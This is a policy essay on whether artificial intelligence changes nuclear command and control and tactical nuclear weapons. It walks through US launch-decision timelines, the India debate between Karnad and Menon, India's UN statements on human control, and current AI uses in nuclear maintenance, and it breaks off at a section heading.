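# Whether Artificial Intelligence Changes Nuclear Command and Control and Tactical Nuclear Weapons

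## Nuclear command, tactical weapons and AI: what the question asks

Nine states own nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that these states had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, including about 9,745 in military stockpiles for potential use. Each state needs nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which is the people, procedures, sensors and networks it uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and pass orders to its forces.

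Computers have been part of nuclear command and control since the 1950s, when the United States linked its air-defence centres through one of the first computer networks (Cortino and Murphy 2026, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). Artificial intelligence (AI) is newer, and analysts disagree about how much it matters. Some expect it to change how states detect attacks, how leaders decide, which forces survive a first strike and which threats an opponent believes. Others think these fears are overstated, or that a state mostly harms itself by renouncing the technology early. The debate includes tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield, because they would bring the nuclear decision into a fast conventional war.

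### Deterrence and the forces that survive

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making sure the attacker would suffer unacceptable losses in return. This requires the victim to be able to retaliate with whatever forces survive a surprise attack, which is called a second strike. A disarming first strike is meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces, or its means of commanding them, before the opponent can use them. If either side comes to think such a strike is possible, both have a reason to attack first in a crisis.

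Submarines at sea are hard to find, and bombers can leave their bases early, but missile silos can't move, so their owner has to assume that the enemy knows where they are. A leader who learns that missiles are heading for the silos can launch on warning, which means retaliating after sensors report the attack but before the warheads explode. The leader can also "ride out" the attack and retaliate later with whatever survives. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that American forces could absorb a first strike and that the Biden administration said in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching on warning. American forces nevertheless remain ready to do so.

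Congress ordered a study of the time pressure on a president deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. The resulting paper, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), advised keeping the option to launch promptly, because a visible ability to fire fast complicates an attacker's plans. It also judged that the pressure falls as weapons and command links become harder to destroy, since waiting is then less risky. Critics of prompt launch argue, according to the Congressional Research Service, that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and that a president who had acted on one within a missile's flight time would have started a global nuclear war. (The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov faced a similar false alarm in 1983.) Defenders reply that nothing compels a president to fire, and that few presidents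 would read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. The dispute is largely about how much a leader can learn in a few minutes.

### One warning, minute by minute

American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions, listed in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025). Shanahan, a retired general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

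- Force management: assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces and their weapons.
- Planning: drawing up and revising plans for nuclear use.
- Situation monitoring: collecting, assessing and sharing information on forces, possible targets and events of interest.
- Decision-making: the assessment, review and consultation that come before an order.
- Force direction: carrying out a decision to fire, to stop, or to destroy or disable weapons.

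Cortino and Murphy expect these to blur in a crisis, as people try to reconcile conflicting reports under time pressure. The underlying system has more than 250 components, added piecemeal over decades. It must ensure that weapons always fire on a president's order and never fire without one, two requirements that are in tension.

Land-based missiles fired from Russia would take about thirty minutes to reach the United States. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the most detailed public timetable of what would follow such a launch. The timetable is an expert reconstruction by Blair, a former missile launch officer, not an official schedule.

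About one minute after launch, infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines. The data go to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado, to Strategic Command in Nebraska, which is responsible for nuclear operations, and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. By minute four, the warning teams must rate their confidence that missiles threaten North America as none, medium or high. If it is medium or high, officers spend the next five minutes reaching the president and dialling in whichever advisers they can find. The head of Strategic Command then has roughly a minute to describe the threat, explain the possible responses and their consequences (mainly civilian deaths in Russia), and recommend a response.

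Up to this point, the evidence of an attack comes mostly from satellites. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* sets out four steps for handling a warning. Sensors detect an event, and analysts combine the data with intelligence, check by voice with the sensor sites that the data are valid, and then judge how likely it is that an attack is in progress. The department wants two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, because a fault that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. But the ground radars detect the missiles only in mid-flight, between minutes ten and fifteen. In Blair's timeline, the president deliberates from minute ten to minute seventeen, so the radar data arrive while the president is already weighing a response. Knight-Boyle (2025) points out in *All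 the King's Weapons* that a president might even order a launch before the radars have provided any data.

The options come from a book of preplanned strikes, which a military aide carries in a briefcase near the president at all times. Planners can build a new option during a crisis, but only a small one if they are in a hurry. At about minute seventeen the president gives the order, and the Pentagon command centre checks a code on a card known as the "biscuit", which proves only who is speaking. By minute twenty the centre has sent a launch message. According to Knight-Boyle, the message is only about 150 characters long and contains the chosen plan, the launch time, and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons.

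Launch crews compare the message with sealed codes in their safes. The crews of land-based missiles then vote by turning keys. Each squadron of fifty missiles has five crews of two officers, and two votes are enough to launch, so a launch would go ahead even if the other six officers refused. Nobody can recall a missile in flight. In Blair's timetable, the land-based missiles leave between minutes 22 and 27, the first Russian warheads explode between minutes 27 and 30, and American submarines start firing at about minute 35.

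Blair's figures leave the president about seven minutes to think, and the Congressional Research Service cites analysts who say less than ten. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, subtracts the time needed to rule out a false alarm and to get the missiles out of their silos, which leaves two or three minutes at best. All of these estimates assume missiles launched from Russian territory. A missile from a submarine near the American coast could land in half the time, at around minute fifteen, when the president in Blair's timeline would still be deliberating.

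Many nuclear decisions would look very different from this. A crisis could build over days or weeks, or a president could consider using nuclear weapons first, with no missiles in the air. Knight-Boyle borrows the political scientist Peter Feaver's distinction between the military waking the president and the president waking the military. The distinction matters for AI because different software could be used in each situation. In a seven-minute window, almost nothing matters except processing the warning. Over a week, staffs have time to commission forecasts, compare options and write papers, and AI could advise them at any of those steps.

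Other states organise nuclear command differently. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes collective bodies in India and Pakistan. India has a Political Council under the prime minister, supported by an Executive Council. Pakistan has a National Command Authority, also under its prime minister, and a Strategic Plans Division that runs nuclear matters. Both countries keep their command hubs close to the political centre, which tightens control but raises the worry that a single failure could break the whole chain.

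### Tactical and strategic weapons

Strategic nuclear weapons are meant to strike an opponent's homeland, cities or long-range forces, while tactical nuclear weapons are meant for use on or near the battlefield. Tactical weapons usually have a short range and often a low yield, which is explosive power measured in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). Many official documents use the term "nonstrategic" instead of "tactical", and no agreed legal definition exists.

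The Congressional Research Service's *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons* (2022) finds exceptions to all the usual criteria for separating strategic from nonstrategic weapons. Range was a fair guide during the Cold War, but some early Soviet submarine missiles flew only about 500 miles and still counted as strategic because the submarines patrolled close to American shores. Yield became a poor guide once better accuracy let small warheads destroy targets that had required large ones. Many analysts therefore define nonstrategic weapons as those the strategic arms treaties don't cover. That definition was simple, but the last of those treaties, New START, expired in February 2026.

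The American W76-2 warhead is hard to classify as tactical or strategic. The navy first sent it to sea in late 2019, and the Federation of American Scientists' *US Deploys New Low-Yield Nuclear Submarine Warhead* estimates its yield at about five kilotons, roughly a third of the Hiroshima bomb's. On yield alone, it looks tactical. But it is carried by the Trident, a long-range submarine missile, and one or two Tridents with this warhead share a submarine with about eighteen others that carry warheads of 90 or 455 kilotons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Deploys Low-Yield Nuclear Warhead* quotes a statement in which the Pentagon official John Rood called it a "low-yield strategic weapon".

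Russian officers who detected a single Trident missile in flight could not tell its yield. For the strike to stay limited, they would have to conclude, in the middle of a war, that it was not the start of a much larger attack. For that reason, the Federation of American Scientists finds it inconceivable that a president would approve the missile's use against Russia. Supporters of the low-yield Trident warhead argue that aircraft carrying low-yield bombs might not get through Russian air defences, so only a fast missile can persuade Moscow that a limited nuclear strike would draw a response in kind.

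Russia's Iskander, a short-range ground-launched missile, is dual-capable, meaning it can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and its range does not show which one it carries. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026*, include it among the dual-capable weapons that Russia has fired in its war in Ukraine. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons* notes that Russia could put nuclear warheads on missiles of this type and use them as nonstrategic nuclear weapons. Knight-Boyle observes that warning sensors cannot distinguish between the two warheads. To find out which one a missile carries, a defender must watch storage sites, convoys and crews before launch, or wait for the impact.

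James Mattis, then US secretary of defense, rejected the category of tactical nuclear weapons before Congress in 2018: "Any nuclear weapon used any time is a strategic game changer." He may well be right about the consequences, but practical differences remain. A weapon that has to be near the front is easier to overrun, and its commanders may want authority to fire it before they lose it. AI might affect these questions of command separately from any effect it has on long-range forces.

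### Three kinds of software under one name

People use "AI" for at least three kinds of software in this debate, and a claim that holds for one can be false for another.

Fixed-rule automation follows instructions that a programmer wrote, and the same input always gives the same output. Missile-warning computers have long worked this way, according to Mishra and Reiner (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. The software uses sensor data to identify a launch and its trajectory, and a human operator checks the result. Nuclear planners have favoured such systems because engineers can verify how they reach a result. The Soviet Perimeter system, designed to send launch orders if the leadership was dead, also came from this era of automation.

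In machine learning, an algorithm adjusts a model using data until the model picks out the right patterns, without anyone writing the rules. Deep learning does this with many layers of simple computing units, and it works well on patterns that are hard to put into words, such as the sound of a submarine or the shape of a launcher in a satellite image. The model is only as good as its data, which is a serious limit for early warning because no one has ever recorded a real nuclear missile attack. Dumbacher calls producing good training data for this purpose a notable challenge. Missile tests and simulations can substitute for real data only to the extent that they resemble what an enemy would do.

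Language models are a type of machine learning with much wider uses. They are trained on large amounts of text and produce text, including advice and plans. A single model can summarise intelligence, draft military options and write a case for one of them, and some models now work as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In September 2025 Shanahan judged even the most advanced models too brittle, biased and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since then, which weakens the objection about brittleness more than the one about opacity.

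Nuclear command already involved speed and automation before AI. Learned models add behaviour that no programmer specified, so an engineer cannot read the program to find out what it will do in an unfamiliar case. Language models also give reasons in fluent prose, whereas older warning computers gave operators an alarm that they recognised as such. A tired official may treat those reasons as a colleague's view, so automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, could take a different form with language models.

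### A test for meaningful change

AI makes a meaningful difference to nuclear command or tactical nuclear weapons if it changes who decides, what the decider knows and how soon, which forces survive, or which threats an opponent believes. Speeding up an existing function does not count unless it changes at least one of these.

Blair's timetable helps to show which changes are important. The command centre needs about two minutes to format and send the launch order. Software that did this in one minute would deliver the same order sooner, but nothing important would change unless the president got the extra minute to think. If a model could provide from satellite data alone the confidence that now has to wait for radar data, the president would hear a firmer judgement at the start of the briefing instead of halfway through deliberating. That change would be important even if the judgement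 were wrong. By the same test, a reliable method of tracking submarines would count as an important change, but a better missile maintenance schedule would not, however useful it was.

Specialists differ on how much of today's activity would pass the test. Dumbacher doubts that AI is necessarily changing nuclear policy, since most upgrades to American nuclear systems replace analogue equipment with digital and do not necessarily add machine learning. Dumbacher sees planning, the merging of intelligence data and early warning as the likely exceptions. Shanahan worries more about software outside the nuclear system. A model that sorts images for conventional forces can shape what a leader believes about an enemy's intentions, and the leader's advisers may not know that a model was involved. If the test is what the decider knows, it is right to look this widely, because leaders draw on all of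 these channels. Doing so also makes claims harder to prove, since someone has to trace the path from a piece of software to a nuclear decision.

Threats can gain or lose credibility without any such path. Shanahan warns that the mere perception that a state is bringing AI into its nuclear command, or considering reducing human oversight, could be destabilising. An opponent might then change its plans in response to a system that works badly or that nobody has built.

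## Karnad against Menon: renouncing AI and renouncing tactical weapons

Indian officials say very little in public about AI in nuclear forces. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) found that a 2022 defence ministry report on military AI does not contain the word "nuclear", and that Indian envoys to the UN refused to discuss the subject. Academics and retired officers do most of the arguing, and in the spring of 2023 two veterans of India's nuclear debates quarrelled over the issue.

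Prakash Menon, a retired lieutenant general and former military adviser to India's National Security Council, published two articles in ThePrint, an Indian news site. On 4 April he argued that India should not build tactical nuclear weapons, and on 16 May he asked India to declare that AI would not launch its nuclear weapons autonomously. Bharat Karnad replied angrily to both on 19 May in *A lot of Twaddle about AI and nuclear weapons, tacnukes*. Karnad, a strategist at the Centre for Policy Research in New Delhi, had served on the group that drafted India's nuclear doctrine. He wants India to build tactical weapons in large numbers, and he thinks it foolish to renounce AI in nuclear forces while the technology is young.

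Karnad cites a different Menon, the diplomat Shivshankar Menon, as evidence that the general is out of touch. Shivshankar Menon was India's national security adviser until 2014.

### The doctrine they are arguing about

India's government published its nuclear doctrine on 4 January 2003. India keeps what it calls a credible minimum deterrent and promises not to use nuclear weapons first, though it reserves the right to use them in response to a major biological or chemical attack. If an enemy strikes first, Indian retaliation "will be massive and designed to inflict unacceptable damage" (quoted in Rej, 2017, *India is Not Changing its Policy on No First Use*).

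India's no-first-use policy determines when it would fire nuclear weapons, while its promise of "massive" retaliation concerns the scale of the response. A state could keep either commitment without the other.

India also declines to distinguish tactical from strategic nuclear weapons. Sood (2026), in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, attributes this to the region's short decision times and dense populations. India's official view is that nuclear weapons exist to deter nuclear threats and have no use in fighting a war.

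### Menon's case against tactical weapons

Menon's April article, *Should India make tactical nukes to counter China?*, accepts and builds on the official view.

1. India will use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, and the retaliation will be massive. That leaves no role for a small battlefield weapon.
2. Any nuclear explosion has strategic effects, whatever its yield, because the other side remains free to answer with something bigger. Amid fear and distrust, two governments could not conduct a controlled exchange of limited strikes.
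3. Pakistan's tactical weapons are supposed to make up for defeat in a conventional war. India prepares for limited wars, and its use of force has so far stayed narrow enough in area, aims, time and scale never to approach Pakistan's nuclear threshold.
4. China would start a "big fight" only to seize Indian territory across the Himalayas. The terrain, India's defences and China's need to keep forces for Taiwan all make that unlikely.
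5. India therefore has no gap for tactical weapons to fill, so long as it keeps its promise of no first use and its belief that nuclear weapons have no military role.

Menon concedes that the argument for tactical weapons has some theoretical merit, because a limited nuclear exchange would be better than a full one. He also admits that the third premise has a dangerous side. India believes it can fight a limited war under the nuclear shadow, while Pakistan expects its tactical weapons to stop India from starting one, and they cannot both be right.

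Sood reviews the crises of 2016, 2019 and 2025 and finds that India widened and intensified its response to terrorist attacks, and that Pakistan hit back harder in the last two. Leaders on both sides still contained the fighting and were more restrained about nuclear weapons than outsiders usually assume. The record therefore still supports Menon, but each crisis has left less room to fight without crossing the nuclear threshold, and he was relying on that room.

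On China, Sood largely agrees with him. Neither government has used nuclear rhetoric against the other since their troops clashed in eastern Ladakh in 2020, and Sood thinks China is unlikely to make nuclear threats over a remote area that matters less to it than Taiwan. But he warns that China's arsenal is growing fast and that India needs to watch for a shift to launch on warning.

At the end of the article, Menon proposes that India replace "massive" retaliation in its doctrine with "punitive" retaliation, the original formula of the strategist K. Subrahmanyam. He calls the change semantic and writes that it would give India more flexibility and deal better with an enemy's possible use of low-yield weapons.

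This is hard to reconcile with Menon's first premise, as Karnad saw at once. A no-first-use policy does not exclude small weapons, since a state can retaliate with them as easily as with large ones. The word "massive" excludes them, but Menon wants to drop it.

### Menon's case for a pledge on AI

The May article, which ThePrint published as *India should declare that AI will not be used to autonomously launch* nuclear weapons, is mainly about how India's arsenal and leaders could survive a first strike. The pledge takes up three sentences near the end.

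1. AI, quantum computing, hypersonic missiles and other new technologies can affect nuclear weapons, the surveillance that finds them and the networks that command them. They help attackers and defenders alike.
2. A state that promises not to strike first must be able to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. India should therefore develop these technologies and build them into a modernised arsenal.
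3. Human wisdom must not give way to the promises of machines.
4. India should therefore declare that its AI will not launch nuclear weapons autonomously. The United States has already made such an announcement, and the two countries could cooperate on the matter.

Menon wants plenty of technology in nuclear forces and expects AI to help protect command networks against cyber attack. He would also have India consider three separate leadership groups, ideally two underground and one in the air, so that somebody with authority survives to give the order. This proposal matters for the pledge because the usual reason for letting a machine launch is the fear that an enemy will kill everyone entitled to decide, and Menon addresses that fear by adding more people who can make the decision.

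Menon's argument for the pledge itself is thin. A reader commenting under Karnad's post complained that Menon's only reason was that the Americans had done it, which is slightly unfair given the third premise. But Menon does not discuss false alarms, software errors or automation bias, which are the best reasons for such a pledge.

### Karnad's reply on AI

Karnad objects on four grounds.

1. AI is at a formative stage, and nobody yet knows the range of its military uses. Even the United States and China, which lead the field, are slow to pass judgement on it.
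2. A state should not give up leverage before it has acquired any. India has a habit of doing so, or of negotiating the leverage away once it has it.
3. India's example would move nobody. To think otherwise exaggerates the country's influence.
4. India has paid heavily for earlier acts of restraint, above all the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests and the moratorium on testing that it announced in 1998.

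Karnad concludes that India should not forswear AI in its nuclear forces and "deterrence infrastructure". But Menon asked India to rule out only one use, autonomous launch, and urged it to adopt AI elsewhere in the arsenal. Karnad also says Menon hoped India's gesture would set an example to the world. Menon does not express this hope in his article, and by his account India would be following the United States.

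Uncertainty about a technology is a good reason not to ban all of it, but a weaker reason to allow a use that could start a nuclear war by mistake. The leading states were also less undecided than Karnad suggests. Saalman notes that the United States had already promised in its 2022 nuclear review to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Evidently neither government thought it had to finish working out what AI could do for it before settling this point.

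The argument about leverage is stronger. A state that announces a limit unilaterally gets nothing in return, whereas one that waits might trade its limit for another state's. How much India would lose depends on whether it could ever want a machine to launch its weapons. Rej describes a situation in which it might. A Pakistani missile could arrive in about five minutes, perhaps aimed at the leadership in Delhi, and the prime minister might have to authorise retaliation before it landed or else give commanders authority in advance. Someone who wanted to keep automated launch available would start from this scenario, but Karnad names no circumstance in which India would benefit from it.

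Karnad's post does not propose autonomous launch or discuss false alarms, either. A reader could accept all four of his premises and still sign Menon's pledge, because arguing against renouncing AI does not address whether AI should be allowed to launch nuclear weapons.

The omission is more serious given what Karnad had proposed a year earlier. In *Ukraine in mind, India needs a nuclear option against China* (March 2022), he called for forward batteries of Agni missiles able to launch on warning, which he described as a "short fuse deterrent". Such a force depends on the quality of the warning. Shivshankar Menon says in an interview, published as *Conversation with Shivshankar Menon on Indian Nuclear weapon program Part 2* (Kanavi, 2026), that India lacks a robust early warning system. If he is right, an advocate of launch on warning needs to deal with false alarms first, whether software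 or an officer reads the screen.

### What earlier restraint cost India

The most detailed part of Karnad's reply on AI is historical. He says that Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, campaigned for a test ban in the 1950s and then signed the 1963 treaty, which outlawed tests in the atmosphere and under water. That left only underground tests, which cost far more. In March 1964 India opened a plant that could extract plutonium for weapons, but Nehru held back on moral grounds. Karnad argues that if India had tested promptly, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 would have recognised it as a nuclear-weapon state along with China.

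The last step is partly sound. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and India had not. But the 1963 test ban did not prevent India from doing so, because it allowed underground tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it and went on testing underground, and India itself tested underground in 1974 and 1998. The ban made a bomb more expensive, but India's delay in deciding to build one did more to make it miss the date, though missing it may not have harmed India.

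The second case is harder to settle. Karnad says that Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee announced the 1998 moratorium partly to please Washington, although officials had been warned that the hydrogen bomb tested that year was a dud. This, he says, left India with a high-yield weapon that nobody believes in. The nuclear scientist P. K. Iyengar also doubted that the test was a full success. Shivshankar Menon, by contrast, tells Kanavi that the moratorium rested on scientific advice that India could develop its weapons further without testing, and that India remains free to test if its security requires it. He points out that the scientists responsible for the programme vouch for the weapons, and he compares the quarrel over the yield to counting angels on the head of a pin. Menon defends the policy as one would expect of a former official, but he does not say what the yield was.

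If Karnad is right about both episodes, India gave up or put off experiments each time, and with them knowledge it could not easily get in another way. A pledge against autonomous launch would not stop any experiments. India could still train models on satellite images, use them to defend its networks and test them in war games. It could also withdraw the pledge in a day, whereas it could not go back and test before 1967. The history is a fair warning against keeping AI out of nuclear forces altogether, but it has little bearing on the narrower promise Menon asked for.

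### Karnad's case for tactical weapons

Karnad's argument is stronger here. His reasoning, drawn from the 2023 post and the earlier article on China, is as follows.

1. No enemy will believe that India would answer a small nuclear attack with a massive one.
2. A believable threat has to match the attack, which means punitive or flexible response.
3. To match attacks of different sizes, India needs a large stockpile of tactical weapons, with yields of 2, 5 and 10 kilotons.
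4. Pakistan promises early use of such weapons if it is losing a conventional war, and only a gullible person would trust China's claim to have none.
5. Menon himself wants punitive retaliation, so he has accepted the reason for tactical weapons without noticing.

The first premise is strong. Suppose Pakistan fires one five-kiloton weapon at an Indian armoured column on Pakistani soil. Sood puts each country's arsenal at roughly 160 to 180 warheads. If India's massive reply destroyed nine-tenths of Pakistan's warheads, sixteen to eighteen would remain for use against Indian cities. An Indian prime minister would be risking Delhi and Mumbai over a column already lost, and Pakistani generals can make the same calculation.

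People who reject Karnad's other views agree with his criticism of massive retaliation. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center in Washington, wrote in 2017 that views like Karnad's had little influence on Indian doctrine. In the same essay, he called the threat of such retaliation deeply flawed because it lacks credibility and yet invites uncontrolled escalation.

Rej offers the best defence of the threat, which is that Pakistan only has to think it possible that India would carry it out. Since India leaves the details vague, Pakistani planners must consider the worst. That may well deter a government with time to think, but it is less likely to deter an army that is collapsing and believes it has little left to lose.

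The third premise is the weak one, since yield is only one way to scale a response. India could also vary the number of weapons it fires, or choose an airbase instead of a city. Ten kilotons is about two-thirds of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, so a weapon at the top of Karnad's range is hardly small. Menon could resolve the contradiction in the fifth premise by saying that punitive retaliation means fewer warheads or different targets, with the weapons India already has. He does not say so, or explain what the added flexibility would consist of.

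Karnad also gives too little support for his demand for a *large* stockpile. If a limited exchange ended after one or two strikes, India would need only a few tactical weapons. It would need many only if the exchange continued for many rounds, and by then the attempt to keep the war limited would be failing as Menon predicts. In the blog post, Karnad does not explain why an enemy that had not stopped after the second weapon would stop after the tenth, though he refers readers to his 2002 book for the full argument.

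Karnad again misstates Menon's position when he says that Menon takes Beijing's word that it has no tactical weapons. Menon wrote of a threat from "possibly China's" tactical weapons and said only that China had not admitted to having any. The Centre for Air Power Studies, an Indian defence institute, describes China as silent on the matter, which is different from a denial. Distrust of China is still reasonable, because its conventional and nuclear missiles share command structures and an outsider would have trouble telling them apart. But Karnad presents no evidence that China has tactical weapons, and even if it does, that alone would not show that India needs them too.

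Karnad's account of American history contains a mistake that affects his argument. He says that Washington conceived massive retaliation when the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb, and quickly dropped it after the Soviet test of 1949. But the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced the policy in January 1954, more than four years after that test. The United States therefore adopted the threat against an opponent that already had the bomb, the situation in which Karnad considers it absurd. His broader lesson still holds, because American leaders did move away from massive retaliation as Soviet forces became better able to strike back, and both of India's nuclear rivals can strike back now.

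### Other Indian objections

In his 2022 article, Karnad had called for more than retaliation in kind. He proposed that India abandon its no-first-use policy for China alone and place nuclear demolition charges in the Himalayas to bring mountainsides down on advancing Chinese troops. He argued that India could not win a long conventional war against a country with a far stronger arms industry.

Abhishek Saxena, a researcher at the Centre for Air Power Studies, replied that year in ThePrint's *India's nuclear doctrine not useless. Stay with no-first-use*. He argued that nuclear weapons do not help troops take or hold ground, and that India had shown conventional forces could deal with Chinese pressure when it seized heights on the Kailash Range in August 2020. He added that nobody knows how to keep a limited nuclear strike from growing into a general war, and that China might not back down.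 Karnad had recommended as a model the Russian practice of using a nuclear weapon early to end a conventional war. Saxena said this was at best an outdated version of Russian doctrine, because Russia had been modernising its conventional forces since 2008 to depend less on nuclear weapons.

These are good objections to using nuclear weapons first, and the second applies to any limited nuclear war. But they do not refute Karnad's narrower 2023 argument, because a state that rejects first use entirely may still be unsure how it would respond to a small nuclear attack.

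Shivshankar Menon objects to tactical weapons because they weaken central command, and his objection applies even if India kept them only for retaliation. He told Kanavi that such weapons, especially nuclear artillery, often require the leadership to hand authority to much lower levels. He considers that particularly dangerous in South Asia, where warning times are very short and the warning system is poor. When the interviewer pointed out that missile submarines raise the same problem, Menon answered that other countries had solved it by technical means and that central control would remain. Karnad might ask why similar controls would not work on a short-range missile. Part of the answer is that a submarine can hide and wait for orders, while a battery near the front may be overrun.

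*India's nuclear doctrine was built for 2003* (ThePrint, 2026) is by a third Menon, the retired rear admiral Raja Menon. He shares Karnad's impatience with the old doctrine because he fears that satellites and AI-driven tracking will expose India's mobile missiles. He wants more missile submarines as a remedy, and his article does not mention tactical weapons.

### Did India quietly return to punitive response?

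Karnad claims that the argument is already over. He writes that the government and the Strategic Forces Command, which manages India's nuclear weapons, have again followed the punitive or flexible response of the "1998 draft doctrine" since 2011–2014. He adds that this posture automatically requires a large stock of tactical weapons.

Karnad gets two dates wrong, a minor error but an odd one for a member of the drafting group. *India's Nuclear Doctrine* (Chari, 2014) dates the draft doctrine to August 1999. The official doctrine dates from 4 January 2003, but Karnad gives 3 January 2004.

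A bigger problem is that Karnad produces no document and relies on the statements of Shivshankar Menon, who as national security adviser would certainly have known. Menon did tell a journalist that the doctrine had "far greater flexibility than it gets credit for". His 2016 book *Choices* also describes a "gray area" in which India might strike first, if an enemy had declared that it would use nuclear weapons and India was certain that a launch was imminent. The political scientist Vipin Narang, writing in South Asian Voices, took this as a sign that India's commitment to no first use was weakening. But the passage is about when India might fire and doesn't address small, proportionate retaliation.

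When the book discusses the size of India's response, it contradicts Karnad. Shivshankar Menon wrote that if Pakistan used tactical weapons, India would have little incentive to limit its reply, since restraint would only give Pakistan the chance to launch a massive strike. India would be free to undertake what he called a "comprehensive first strike". Krepon found the wording strange, since this would be a second strike, and read it as a restatement of massive retaliation. Shivshankar Menon also opposed tactical weapons for India in the book, arguing that they would add complexity, bring nuclear war closer and not be credible. He still held this view in 2026, when he called them the more destabilising problem.

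Rej examined these passages in 2017 and found too little evidence that India had changed any major part of its doctrine. He did find some room for interpretation, since "massive" need not mean an attack on cities and the targets could include Pakistan's nuclear forces. But that flexibility points towards bigger strikes and better surveillance rather than a stock of two-kiloton weapons.

India's real targeting plans are secret, so Karnad could still be right. The Centre for Air Power Studies notes that India tested devices of less than a kiloton in 1998, so India has at least explored small weapons. But nothing public corroborates a return to punitive response, and the one witness Karnad names gives his case little support. Karnad says Prakash Menon didn't know about the change because military advisers have no part in nuclear decisions. That may be true, but Menon would also not know about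 the change if it had never happened.

### What India did next

India eventually made a statement about AI and nuclear use. The best-known version dates from 24 February 2026, when Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that AI in nuclear command and control "raises questions" and that humans would take the decision to use nuclear weapons (India, 2026). Ambassador Anupam Ray had already made the commitment in almost the same words to a committee of the UN General Assembly on 15 October 2025 (*Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray*, 2025).

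Between those two speeches, India abstained on General Assembly resolution 80/23, which urges states to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions when they bring AI into nuclear command. India (2025) explained its vote in November, when the text was still before the committee. It repeated that humans would decide, but said that the subject was very complex, that states did not share an understanding of the concepts involved, and that AI could improve nuclear command. It also objected to stigmatising a technology as a whole. India's *UNSG Submission* on military AI likewise argues that states should regulate what people do with AI, not the technology itself.

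In *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, Ballawar (2026) instead interprets the abstention as a protest against norms that neglect the security of nuclear states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That would fit India's usual conduct at the UN, but India did not mention this in its official explanation, and the reasons it gave are enough to account for the vote.

On AI, this outcome favours Menon, at least judging by what he wrote rather than Karnad's version of it. Menon wanted India to promise that machines would not launch its weapons, but to use AI elsewhere in its nuclear forces. India has now made a similar promise while defending AI's usefulness in nuclear command. It has lost no visible leverage, since it remains free to develop whatever it likes. There is no sign that Menon's article caused this, and by 2025 several other nuclear states had said similar things.

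The abstention gives Karnad some support. India's complaint about stigmatising a whole technology is close to his own, and his government clearly did not want other countries to define its limits. India's wording is also looser than the declaration Menon asked for, because saying that humans would decide does not quite rule out ever having an automatic system that is able to fire. The Takshashila Institution's *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (2025) goes further than either. The institute, which lists Menon's columns among its publications, recommends that no state include autonomous weapons in its nuclear force.

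India has not announced a tactical arsenal of the kind Karnad calls for or adopted Menon's amendment, so its official threat is still massive retaliation, which both men would replace. The February statement reaffirmed no first use and a credible minimum deterrent, but did not mention tactical weapons or the scale of retaliation.

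## What AI already does in nuclear forces

India's diplomats defend AI's usefulness in nuclear command without saying whether India uses any there. The public record on the United States is much fuller. Its nuclear forces use machine-learning models mostly for supporting work, in maintenance, weapons research, network defence and sorting images, while its warning system still depends heavily on fixed rules. There is no public evidence that any state lets a machine-learning model decide on a launch, or that a language model briefs a leader who is deciding on one.

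People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether AI is already in nuclear command, because they count different software as AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop of thirty specialists, some of them from government. They broadly agreed that AI was already part of nuclear command, mainly in early warning and signal processing, but their main example was what they called classic AI, meaning programs that follow written rules. They thought the United States was probably exploring machine learning too, and they could not tell whether it was considering language models.

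### Maintenance and the stockpile

AI adoption has gone furthest in force management. Saalman describes drones that collect data about the surface of B-52 bombers, which makes maintenance faster and safer. The F-35 program office has chosen a commercial AI platform to help keep the fighter, one version of which can carry nuclear bombs, ready to fly.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, published an AI strategy in March 2024. It wants to use machine learning to speed up simulations, improve the design of parts, and compare inspection data with computer models when certifying those parts. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would use its models, and that some of the work would concern nuclear weapons security. That number covers many kinds of research, so it is a poor measure of how much AI is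 used in work on warheads.

The workshop's participants saw little risk in using AI for maintenance and thought it could make the weapons safer. Most of this work also fails the test for meaningful change. Certification could be an exception, because the United States has not tested a warhead since 1992 and its confidence in the stockpile depends on inspection and simulation. If machine-learning models replaced some of that work and proved unreliable, American leaders could come to doubt their weapons much as Karnad doubts India's hydrogen bomb.

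### Warning, intelligence and network defence

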